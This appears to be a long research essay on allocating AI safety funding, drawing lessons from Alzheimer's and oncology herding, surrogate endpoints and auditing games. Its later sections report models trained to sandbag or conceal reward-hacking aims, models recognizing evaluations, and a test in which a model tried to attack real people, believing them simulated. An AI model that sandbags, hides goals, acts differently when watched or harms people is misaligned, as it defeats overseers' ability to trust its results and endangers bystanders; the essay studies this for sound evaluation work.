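Recording forecasts is the method that improves with use. Reviewers write down the probability of each experimental result in advance, and the funder scores them afterwards. The funder needs roughly 100 resolved forecasts to distinguish a reviewer with a true Brier score of 0.20 from one who always says 50%. A safety organization can collect that many experimental results in a year or two, while comparing the success rates of research agendas could take decades.

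The records can also train other forecasters. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of AI experiments and found that models ranked new experiments much better when they could learn from earlier ones in the same setting, with the rank correlation rising by 0.27. Earlier experiments from other settings also helped. The records need to include failed experiments, or forecasters will overestimate how often experiments succeed.

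A funder can give more weight to reviewers with good track records when judging whether an experiment will succeed. It has no basis for favouring those reviewers when judging whether success would reduce risk, so it should average the judgements of reviewers who start from different assumptions about future AI systems.

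## Field histories and natural experiments: how researchers crowd onto one hypothesis

Averaging reviewers' judgements helps little if they all learned the same theory. A whole field can then back one idea for decades. Economists call it herding when researchers or firms choose an idea partly because others have chosen it. The most debated case is research on Alzheimer's disease.

### The amyloid hypothesis

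The brains of people who die with Alzheimer's disease contain plaques, which are clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed in *Science* that the build-up of this fragment starts the disease and leads to the other damage, including tangles of a second protein called tau.

The genetic evidence for this idea is strong, and few drug targets have better. People with Down syndrome have an extra copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid-beta comes from, and most develop plaques by about 40. Some families with early Alzheimer's carry mutations in that gene, or in genes for an enzyme that cuts amyloid-beta out of the protein. In 2012 researchers in Iceland reported a rare variant that reduces amyloid production and protects against the disease. But this evidence is about how the disease starts, and it doesn't show whether removing amyloid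 helps someone who already has symptoms.

Trials of Alzheimer's treatments that target amyloid failed for two decades. Researchers stopped giving patients an amyloid vaccine in 2002 because it inflamed some patients' brains. Autopsies later showed that some vaccinated patients had died with severe dementia even though their plaques were almost gone. Lilly's semagacestat and Merck's verubecestat blocked enzymes that produce amyloid, and in some trials patients on them did worse than patients on a placebo. The antibodies bapineuzumab and solanezumab also failed. Biogen stopped two trials of another antibody, aducanumab, in 2019 because it seemed certain to fail, then reanalyzed the data. The FDA approved the drug in 2021 against the advice of its outside experts, based on a surrogate endpoint, the removal of plaques. Biogen discontinued it in 2024.

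Defenders of the amyloid hypothesis explained each failure. Some drugs removed little amyloid, some early trials enrolled patients who had none, and nearly all began treatment at least a decade after plaques start to form. These explanations were reasonable, but they made the failures much less informative. Suppose researchers gave the hypothesis an 80% chance of being right, and expected a trial to fail 85% of the time if it was right and 98% of the time if it was wrong. Ten independent failures would lower the hypothesis's chance of being right to 49%. If all ten trials failed for one shared reason, such as late treatment, they would count as little more than one failure, and the chance would fall only to 78%.

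Critics say the field gave too little support to alternatives to the amyloid hypothesis. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen scientists for the news site STAT, who described losing grants, publications and jobs because they worked on other ideas. Rejected applicants in any field might say the same, so the interviews can't show how much good work went unfunded. But the complaint is plausible, since the people best qualified to review an Alzheimer's grant were mostly amyloid researchers.

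A 2006 paper in *Nature* can't explain the field's commitment to the amyloid hypothesis, though some accounts blame it. The hypothesis was already 14 years old when the paper appeared, and the main drugs were not based on the form of amyloid-beta that the paper reported to impair memory in rats. The paper had more than 2,000 citations and probably misdirected some laboratories. In 2022 *Science* published evidence that someone had manipulated its images, and *Nature* retracted it in 2024.

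### What the newer trials found

Lecanemab and donanemab, two antibodies that remove most of the plaques, finally slowed the disease in large trials in 2022 and 2023. The table compares them with two drugs that work in other ways. The last column shows how much less treated patients declined than the comparison group, in points on the CDR-SB, an 18-point scale of thinking and daily functioning.

| Drug | What it does | Length | Points of decline avoided |
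|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab | Removes amyloid | 18 months | 0.45 |
| Donanemab | Removes amyloid | 18 months | 0.70 |
| Semaglutide (two trials) | Treats diabetes and obesity | 24 months | 0.08 and −0.10, neither distinguishable from zero |
| Diranersen, 60 mg (Phase II) | Reduces production of tau | 22 months | 1.09 |

After 18 months on lecanemab, patients had declined about as much as untreated patients do in 13 months. Brain scans showed swelling in 13% of them, compared with 2% of patients on the placebo. For donanemab, the figures were 24% and 2%. Most patients with swelling had no symptoms from it, but a few died.

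Researchers disagree about whether such benefits matter. In April 2026 a Cochrane review of 17 trials with 20,342 participants called the effect on thinking and dementia severity "trivial", according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Amyloid-targeting Alzheimer's drugs 'probably' not effective* (2026). Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or been withdrawn. The Alzheimer's Association made the same objection in HealthDay's *New Alzheimer's drugs provide no meaningful benefit, major evidence review concludes*, adding that patients in ordinary clinics do about as well as those in the trials. Pooling the trials is a poor way to judge lecanemab, because the drug's own trial is better evidence. Pooling makes more sense for judging the general approach of attacking amyloid, but only if the drugs removed amyloid, and several did not.

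Two trials of semaglutide, with about 3,800 participants, tested a rival to the amyloid hypothesis: that a drug acting on metabolism and inflammation might protect the brain. *Efficacy and safety of oral semaglutide 14 mg flexible dose* (2026) reports that the drug did not slow the disease. Some biomarkers improved by up to about 10%, according to Alzheimer Europe's *Results of EVOKE and EVOKE+ trials show no effect of oral semaglutide*, so this was another case in which a surrogate measure improved but patients' outcomes did not. The manufacturer, Novo Nordisk, said it had always thought success unlikely (quoted by Close Concerns). One failure is weak evidence about other alternatives to amyloid, but it shows that a neglected idea is not necessarily a good one.

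The tau drug looks better so far. Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, reports that patients on the 60 mg dose declined 38% less than those who had started on a placebo. But Bell (2026), in *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer's drugs*, points out that higher doses did no better, which is odd if the benefit comes from lowering tau. Choosing the best of several doses after the results are in also tends to exaggerate the effect.

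### Herding or justified persistence?

The field may have spent 30 years on a poor idea that delayed patients' decline by a few months, or the idea may have been partly right and companies tested it too late in the disease. If the second explanation is correct, earlier treatment should work better. Lilly's TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 trial is testing this by giving donanemab to people who have amyloid but no symptoms, and it was still under way in September, according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026). An earlier trial of this kind failed in 2023 after four and a half years, but it used solanezumab, which does not clear plaques.

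The genetics and the two successful antibodies make it likely that amyloid is one cause of Alzheimer's disease, but the field may still have spent too much on it. If the disease has several causes, researchers could have been right about amyloid and still have done better by moving a third of the money to tau, inflammation and infection in 2000. Their confidence in amyloid was a reason to give it the largest share of the field's prestige and trials, but not almost all of them.

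### Crowded drug targets

By the end of 2024, companies had 59 drugs in development against amyloid's parent protein and 54 against tau, so tau had nearly caught up. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* (2025), the source of these counts, found much heavier crowding on other targets. Thirty-seven targets, 2% of the total, had at least 50 drugs each, and those drugs made up a quarter of the pipeline. PD-1, a protein that restrains the immune system's attack on tumors, had 194, and PD-L1, which binds to it, had 191. The number of targets entering the pipeline for the first time fell from about 100 in 2015 to 30 in 2024, while the number of drugs nearly doubled.

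McKinsey's *Charting the path to patients* calls a target "herded" if more than five drugs are aimed at it. Such targets made up 16% of the ten largest companies' pipelines in 2000 and 68% in 2020.

Counts like these can overstate the waste. The Cancer Research Institute's 2022 report, *Cancer Immunotherapy Clinical Trials Continue to Grow Globally*, counted 5,683 trials involving PD-1 or PD-L1 drugs, nearly four times as many as in 2017. But many of these trials combined an existing drug with a new one, and together they tested almost 300 other targets, so some of the work was exploratory. Still, according to AJMC's *Trials for cancer immunotherapies grows significantly from 2017 to 2021*, the institute's researchers thought trials were becoming too numerous for the available patients, and FDA officials called the field the "Wild West".

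Many companies developed drugs against TIGIT, another protein that restrains the immune system, on thin evidence. *The ballad of TIGIT* describes the trial that started the rush, in which Roche gave 135 lung cancer patients a standard treatment with or without a TIGIT drug. Tumors shrank in 31% of those who got the drug and 16% of those who did not. With so few patients, the true difference could have been anything from about 1 to 29 percentage points. *TIGIT in cancer* reports that in the large trial that followed, patients on the drug lived a median of 23.1 months instead of 16.9, but the difference was not statistically significant. Several competitors then abandoned their own drugs. Zhang, Osipenko and Hickman (2026), in *Human and financial consequences of herding in oncology drug development*, counted 21 companies, 30 drugs, 220 trials and nearly 49,000 patients, at a cost of at least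 $3.1 billion. By November 2025 no regulator had approved any of the drugs.

Researchers had earlier crowded onto IGF-1R, a growth-factor receptor, although drugs targeting it had looked weak in animals. Jentzsch, Osipenko and colleagues (2023) found in *Costs and Causes of Oncology Drug Attrition* that 16 of these drugs went through 183 trials without one approval. In half of the published animal results they analyzed, tumor growth fell by less than 50%.

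LifeSciVC's *Biotech Wisdom Of The Crowds* (2025), a venture investor's blog post, defends crowding on the grounds that nobody knows which version of a drug will be best until late trials, so many attempts give patients a better drug, more choice and lower prices. Lipitor, for years the world's best-selling drug, was the fifth statin on the US market. The investor concedes that crowding takes money, patients and managers away from other diseases, and that poor copies survive for 5 to 10 years before a trial shows they are poor. The defense depends on a trial eventually identifying the best product, and on buyers being able to choose it.

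### What makes companies crowd?

Counts can't distinguish herding from many companies independently noticing the same good target, but natural experiments come closer. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2021), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, measured how much each new drug's chemical structure overlapped with those of earlier candidates. More than 15% of new candidates shared over 80% of their structure with a previous one. Compared with other drugs for the same disease, a drug one standard deviation more novel was 24% less likely to win approval, but its patents were worth about 10% more. Because the patent value already allows for the risk of failure, the more novel drug must be worth about 45% more if it is approved (1.10 ÷ 0.76), ignoring development costs.

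Companies might make few novel drugs because good ones are scarce, or because they want to avoid failures. To separate these explanations, Krieger and colleagues used Medicare Part D, which extended US drug coverage for older people and raised some companies' expected income. They compared companies that sold the same share of their drugs to older people and had the same average patent life left, but only some of these companies had their longer patents on the drugs that older people take. Those companies developed more drugs. For each 10% rise in R&D spending, they started 10 to 16% more novel candidates and at most 3% more close copies.

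The new drugs were for patients of all ages, so the companies were not simply chasing the new demand. Companies that already had large cash reserves did not respond, which also suggests that fear of running short of cash had held the others back. Cash-rich start-ups were found to push weak drugs forward, but they had one or two drugs and managers with jobs to lose, while a company with products on sale can survive a failure. More money seems to lead people to take better risks when they can survive being wrong about any one project.

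Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, looked at what companies do when a competitor's drug fails. The failure leaves more of the market for everyone else, but it is also bad news about the technology. Krieger followed drugs in Phase II between 1997 and 2014:

| What the failed drug had in common with the company's own | Change in the rate at which the company stopped |
|---|---|
| Same disease and same technology | More than doubled |
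| Different disease, same technology | Up 18% |
| Same disease, different technology | No change on average |

Companies therefore learn from each other's failures. Krieger estimates that without this learning, they would have spent over $2 billion more on Phase II trials. Companies that have crowded onto one hypothesis can abandon it quickly, but only after someone runs a trial that clearly fails and has to disclose the failure.

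### Why joining the crowd can be rational

A competitor's trial gives a company free information, which can make it worth developing a drug even when a rival is pursuing the same idea. Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of being sound and, if it is, a drug based on it has a 60% chance of success. The drug costs 20 to start and 30 to finish, and would earn 150. A company working alone loses 5 on average (0.3 × 150 − 50). With a rival, the drug would earn only 130, but the rival's trial might show whether the technology is sound before the company has to pay the 30. In that case, the company gains 4 on average (0.5 × (0.6 × 130 − 30) − 20).

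*Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) found that companies find it easier to evaluate drugs that build on established science, although novel drugs more often inspire later successful ones. Since much of the benefit of a novel drug goes to other companies, each company has a reason to leave novel drugs to the others. Managers also have a reason to avoid unusual projects, because they may lose their jobs if they fail alone but keep them if everyone else fails too.

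Crowding can arise even when everybody reasons well and nobody fears for their career. Suppose laboratories choose between two hypotheses, one after another. Each has private evidence that points to the right hypothesis 70% of the time, and can see what earlier laboratories chose but not why. It tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced. Once the first two have made the same choice, every later laboratory should copy them, whichever hypothesis its own evidence favors. The whole field then has a 25% chance of settling on the wrong hypothesis. If 21 laboratories instead pooled their evidence and followed the majority, the chance of error would be under 3%. Publishing the evidence behind a choice, including doubts and failed experiments, is therefore much more useful than announcing the choice alone.

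### How concentrated is safety research?

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the broadest public map of the field. It estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, work on "iterative alignment" (adjusting a model's behavior through training and correcting the problems that appear), while 10 to 50 work on removing dangerous knowledge from models. These numbers are rough, because a similar public estimate in 2023 put about 1,000 people on this kind of training work, and it is unlikely that half of them left.

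Grants are distributed differently. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted the 2024 technical grants of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and found that 68% of $28 million went to evaluations and benchmarks, mostly through one call for proposals. Funding for everything else was on course to fall to $10.8 million, from $62.1 million in 2022. The analysis took a few hours and classified most grants by name alone. Coefficient Giving later put its 2024 technical total at $46 million, so the analysis missed about $18 million. Depending on where that money went, the share for evaluations could have been anywhere from about 41% to 81%.

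Even the higher figure would not prove that the funder was herding, because better tests raise the value of other agendas and companies were already paying for a lot of training work. However, the analysis raises the fair objection that knowing when a dangerous system has arrived does not stop anyone from building or using it.

Both counts leave out a lot. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and excluded work on misuse and policy. It also admits that its count mostly captures problems people can already write papers about. Neither count measures computing power, which may be distributed very differently from staff or grants.

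Sorting research by agenda also hides the assumptions that different agendas share. According to Arb Research, iterative alignment relies on many assumptions, including that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. Another agenda, AI control, instead assumes that a model may already be trying to get around its safeguards, and looks for ways to use it safely anyway. The two therefore hedge each other on deception, even if the same company funds both. But most work on each agenda uses current language models, and would lose much of its value if dangerous systems turned out to be very different.

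### Are the field's errors correlated?

Research groups, like weak tests and reviewers, add little to one another when they share errors. Twenty groups whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much information as three independent groups.

Shared funding, training and tools are good reasons to expect some correlation in safety research. Coefficient Giving supplies more than two-thirds of the money from listed funders. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes Coefficient Giving's support for several of the main training programs, including MATS, the Astra Fellowship and LASR Labs. Coefficient Giving also paid for Arb Research's map. Many groups study the same few open models with the same software. A student can learn which agendas count as promising from a mentor on a Coefficient Giving grant, then apply to Coefficient Giving for money to pursue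 one.

Some evidence suggests that AI safety is less prone to this kind of crowding. AI companies pay for their own safety teams, so a large part of the field doesn't depend on any outside funder. Agendas have also changed quickly. Researchers began studying the internals of language models in earnest only around 2021, and in 2025 a team at Google DeepMind published negative results for sparse autoencoders, one of the most popular tools for this work, and gave them lower priority. Alzheimer's researchers took far longer to reconsider. But the field may be moving from one fashion to the next, in which case its errors would still be correlated at any given time, even though no single error lasts.

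Nobody has measured this correlation for safety researchers, though a rough survey would be inexpensive. A funder could ask 50 researchers to score the same 20 agendas privately, before any discussion, and check whether people from the same program, employer or funder agree more than others do. Strong agreement within these groups would suggest shared influences, but it would not show whether the shared view was wrong.

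### Finding a wrong consensus without a Phase III trial

Researchers got a clear answer about amyloid from trials only once drugs removed most of it. Safety researchers can sometimes test an agenda's premise in the same way, by creating the conditions its success would produce without first solving its hardest problem. For example, interpretability researchers could build a small model whose mechanism they know completely, then give that knowledge to one group of engineers and withhold it from another. If the informed group is no better at predicting or preventing the model's failures, a better method for finding such mechanisms probably wouldn't help either. If the informed group is better, the result supports the premise for small models, but whether it holds for large ones remains unknown.

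Deciding before a test which faults would excuse a failure, as the gate plan requires, would also limit the kind of repeated explanations that followed the amyloid failures. An agenda's critics should help list those faults. They need independent funding to do this well, because learning enough about an agenda to criticize it takes months, and a critic who depends on its supporters for grants has reason to be gentle.

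Accidental changes in funding offer a cheaper source of evidence, much as Medicare Part D did for drug research. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund, then a major supporter of AI safety, stopped paying grants. Some researchers lost funding for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. If they then moved towards the remaining large funder's preferred agendas faster than similar researchers who had never relied on FTX, that would be good evidence that funding, and not only new results, influences which agendas the field considers promising.

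## Experiments with known answers: substitutes for a clinical endpoint in safety research

Natural experiments can show why researchers chose an agenda, but not whether it works. To test whether it works, safety researchers run experiments whose answer they already know, usually because they planted it. They measure a surrogate endpoint in these experiments, and drug researchers have learned from past mistakes that surrogates can be badly misleading.

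### The arrhythmia trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* sets out the argument for suppressing the beats. A heart attack damages the heart's electrical system, which causes extra beats, and these can turn into fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed several drugs that suppressed the beats.

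The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs saved lives. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the patients had at least six extra beats an hour but mild symptoms or none. The researchers randomized only patients whose extra beats one of the drugs had already suppressed, so the drugs had succeeded on the surrogate before the main comparison. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo (3.5%).

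### What it takes to validate a surrogate

*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes three levels of evidence, widely accepted by the agencies that advise health systems on what to pay for:

- **Plausibility:** the surrogate lies on the path from the disease to the outcome.
- **Association within patients:** people with worse scores on the surrogate have worse outcomes.
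- **Agreement across trials:** treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more.

Extra heartbeats had the first two kinds of evidence. Only agreement across trials would have warned doctors, and the agencies give it the most weight. To establish it, statisticians collect randomized trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, then check whether the effect on one predicts the effect on the other. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes one protocol that justified systolic blood pressure with a meta-analysis of randomized trials and another that justified a measure of pulse speed only by its correlation with heart disease and death. *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms* explains that, with enough trials, statisticians can also estimate how much the surrogate must improve before they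 can expect any improvement in the outcome.

For a safety benchmark, association would mean that models with bad scores cause more harm in use. Agreement would mean that the training methods and safeguards that improve the score also reduce the harm. A benchmark can have association without agreement, for example if a training method teaches a model to pass the benchmark and changes nothing else.

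### Searching for planted flaws

Researchers can train a flaw into a model, then test whether investigators who don't know what the flaw is can find it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people.

Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known of these "auditing games". They trained a model to exploit errors in the automated system that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. This suggests that access matters, but one team with limited access is too few to show how much. The game also couldn't measure false alarms, because it included only a flawed model.

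*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included harmless models. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid some of their ability unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but were given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to classify the models by reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They classified one model correctly and wrongly judged all three harmless ones to be sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

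Tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right 19% of the time, so the first result does not prove that the methods are worse than guessing. The game was more informative about remedies. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. Because it sometimes improved the harmless models too, it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

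A game with human investigators is expensive, and the same people can't play it again once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring one country's interests. They used two methods to plant each behavior and two to train the models not to confess it, which gave 56 models. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

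The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which had a second model write many openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. None of the interpretability tools did as well, and they helped on some models but hurt on others. One that pushed a model's internal activity towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the model produced false reports of faults.

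This compares agendas directly, since interpretability and prompting were tested on the same task. But the ranking depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the flaws. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest group of models, while no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group. A funder who had seen only the easy models would have thought the problem nearly solved. The scoring was also lenient, because the investigator had ten guesses and knew that each model was hiding something.

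### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in models. They adjusted the training so that a quirk appeared about equally often whichever method they used, then tried to find it with four interpretability techniques. Some versions of a quirk were much easier to find than others. A quirk was often harder to find when they mixed it into a model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise, than when they added it afterwards. Their models had only about a billion parameters, but they concluded that the results cast substantial doubt on using models with planted quirks to test interpretability techniques.

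The most direct check is *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which studied odd behavior that nobody had planted. One model misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and in one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases and asked an AI predictor whether a given change to the prompt would change the behavior. Three interpretability tools that had helped in auditing games gave the predictor no advantage over reading the conversation.

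They suggest this is because a planted flaw often shows up inside the model as a concept unrelated to the conversation, so an investigator only has to notice what is out of place, while the cause of a natural behavior is usually something in the prompt. The tools' output tended to include both the cause and the behavior, but one tool's output connected them for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

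In medical terms, three treatments improved the surrogate but not a measure closer to the outcome. The comparison is imperfect because finding a hidden behavior and predicting the effect of an edit are different tasks. Natural flaws may also not always be harder to find than planted ones. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might reveal them in its written reasoning, while theirs had none to reveal. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking whether a planted flaw leaves a model's internal activity looking natural, which would at least exclude the most artificial cases.

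### Weak supervisors and strong models

Scalable-oversight researchers pick questions whose answers they already know, then have a supervisor who can't answer them oversee a model that can. In one common version, two copies of a model read a long passage and argue for different answers, and a judge who hasn't read it chooses between them. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that human judges were right 88% of the time after such debates, compared with 60% when they answered unaided.

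Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used a small model as the supervisor. They trained a larger model on the small one's answers, mistakes included, and measured how much of the gap between the two it closed:

(score after training on the supervisor's answers − supervisor's score) ÷ (score after training on correct answers − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, and the large model scores 90% with correct answers and 75% with the supervisor's, the method recovers half of the gap.

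Funders can use these tests to rank oversight methods, but not to predict how any of them would perform on work that nobody can check, which is where developers would need them most. A small model's mistakes may also differ from a person's. A model trained on billions of pages of human writing may imitate human errors much more easily than a small model's, and then the same method would recover less of the gap.

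### What else could produce a good score?

Some safety scores improve as models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of general ability, then compared those scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with capability |
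|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages, used in oversight research | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing what people consider wrong | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight research | 0.78 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

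The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the top four benchmarks look much like additional ability tests. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may have changed since.

A high correlation doesn't make a property unimportant, since more capable models may really be safer in some respects. But scores on these benchmarks will rise with the next generation of models whether or not the agenda achieved anything, so a funder can't tell from a higher score whether the agenda helped. Comparing the same model with and without the new method largely solves this problem. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about the Brier score, which suits comparisons of forecasting techniques on one model but mostly measures accuracy when used to compare different models. Debate experiments that hold the model fixed are therefore less open to this criticism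 than QuALITY's correlation of 0.89 suggests.

Interpretability has its own version of the problem, because a tool may look useful when asking the model would have worked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some explained it falsely, and some were not trained to explain it. When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any tool. When they were false or missing, methods that trace which inputs drive a decision raised prediction accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and the other tools gave no reliable benefit.

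### Models that recognize tests

An AI model might change its test result by working out that it is being tested, whereas a patient can't lower a blood-pressure reading by working out that a trial is under way. AISI found that, in 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

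In its own audit, Anthropic looked for cases where awareness of a test shaped a real choice and found them in 43% of transcripts, up from 32 to 36% for three earlier models. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic has said almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect. Without that information, nobody knows how far to discount the model's good results.

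Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw. A model without the flaw behaves well in a test 98% of the time. A flawed model behaves well 20% of the time if it doesn't suspect it is being tested, and 90% if it does.

| Result | Chance of a flaw if the model suspects nothing | Chance of a flaw if it suspects a test |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 30% | 30% |
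| Behaves well | 8% | 28% |
| Behaves badly | 94% | 68% |

Bad behavior still counts as evidence when a model suspects it is being tested, although good behavior is then almost worthless. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* after an incident at AISI in July, when Mythos 5 tried during a test to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says it believes the situation is simulated.

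Test recognition also distorts comparisons between training methods. If one method makes a model safer and another makes it better at spotting tests, both improve the score, and the second may improve it more. Evaluators could partly guard against this by reporting how often each model suspects a test and by separately scoring the runs where it shows no sign of suspicion.

### Gates and comparisons between agendas

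These tests are good enough to support early gates. In the gate plan for a lie detector, the second team should plant lies by several training methods, since a detector could pass or fail because of the method alone. Failure on nearly all of them would be a fair kill criterion. Success should count for less until the detector also works on behavior that nobody planted. Such cases are cheap to find. Karvonen and colleagues report costs of about $1 to $2 for each one they investigated.

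For harms that already occur, a developer could go further and test whether the substitute measure tracks the real outcome, as regulators want. It could compare many differently trained versions of a model to see whether those with lower sycophancy scores in tests also flatter users less in real conversations. With 13 versions, an observed correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.90. With 50, the interval would narrow to about 0.52 to 0.82. Only developers have enough trained versions and conversations to do this, so a funder would need their cooperation.

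Research agendas can be compared only when they offer tools for the same job, as in *AuditBench*. There is no common scale for comparing finding 58% of planted flaws with recovering half of a performance gap.

Some research agendas have no such test. The clearest example is theoretical work on how a very capable system would form or keep its goals. A computer can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe any system people will build. Research on policy, and on dangers that today's models can't yet pose, has much the same problem.

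A funder who ranks agendas by expected value will tend to leave out those without a test. Suppose ten agendas have a test and ten don't, and the two groups are equally good on average. If test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true value, the highest-scoring agenda has an expected value about 0.77 standard deviations above average. Each agenda without a test has an expected value of exactly average, however good the best of them may be, so these agendas would almost never rank first.

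That may be reasonable, because it makes sense to use information where it exists. But every test in this section uses present-day models, so the agendas that do well all depend on future systems resembling those models. This strengthens the case for dividing the budget by premise before ranking agendas. Expert reviewers can then judge the agendas that have no test. The funder could also pay for attempts to build the missing tests. If a theorist believes that a certain kind of training produces a certain kind of goal, the funder can often ask for a prediction about a small model. A wrong prediction would be informative, but being unable to make one should not disqualify the work.

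## The public record of safety organizations: how they allocate research

Several organizations have published documents about how they divide their safety research. These documents give the organization's stated reasons and sometimes a budget share, a deadline or a stopping rule, but they can't show that the organization chose well.

### An early argument for a portfolio

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argued that different teams should start from different assumptions because nobody knew how advanced AI would work. Teams could differ, for example, on how closely future systems would resemble current ones. Researchers who expect a close resemblance can learn a lot from experiments on today's systems, while those who expect less resemblance have more reason to work from first principles or look for safer designs. Krakovna put company researchers nearer the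 first view and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work, nearer the second.

By this argument, an agenda's value depends partly on what everyone else is doing. Krakovna called MIRI's research controversial but useful because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions. The essay also listed neglected assumptions, such as AI systems being built from many separately trained parts, and suggested that funders could choose by lottery among proposals that passed a quality check.

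Krakovna did not say how much money each assumption should get or when a funder should give up on one. Only "reasonable" assumptions qualify, so someone still has to decide which assumptions are reasonable. A list of assumptions can also miss what matters most. The essay discusses game-playing systems and reinforcement learning but not language models, which most safety researchers now study.

### Anthropic's scenarios and Google DeepMind's assumptions

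"Core Views on AI Safety", which Anthropic published in March 2023, applied similar reasoning to a single company. It described three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic ones, existing training methods are nearly enough to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate ones, safety requires a large scientific effort that could succeed. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can make very capable systems safe, and Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence of this and warn the world.

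In "Core Views on AI Safety," Anthropic said it did not know how hard it would be to make AI safe, so it wanted research that would help across the whole range of scenarios. Better training methods would matter most if the problem was easy, while the company would depend more on research that looks for hidden flaws in those methods if it was hard. This is a good reason to fund both kinds of work, but a manager can't use it to decide how much to spend on each. "Core Views" gave no probabilities for the scenarios and named no result that would lead Anthropic to move money from one kind of work to the other.

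Anthropic's safety research has remained broad. Arb Research listed 13 safety-related teams at the company in 2025. For the company's public agenda, it listed newer documents and "an old vague view", which is probably Core Views. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 50 posts on alignment, 39 from the team that tests for dangerous capabilities and 35 on interpretability. These counts are a poor guide to spending because one post may describe a week's work and another a year's.

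Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concentrates on misuse and on misalignment, where a system knowingly acts against its developers' wishes. To guard against misalignment, it proposes that developers first try to train a safe model, then monitor and restrict it so that it can do little damage if the training failed. The paper assumes that AI will keep developing roughly as it has, without sudden jumps, and favors safeguards that developers can quickly add to existing systems.

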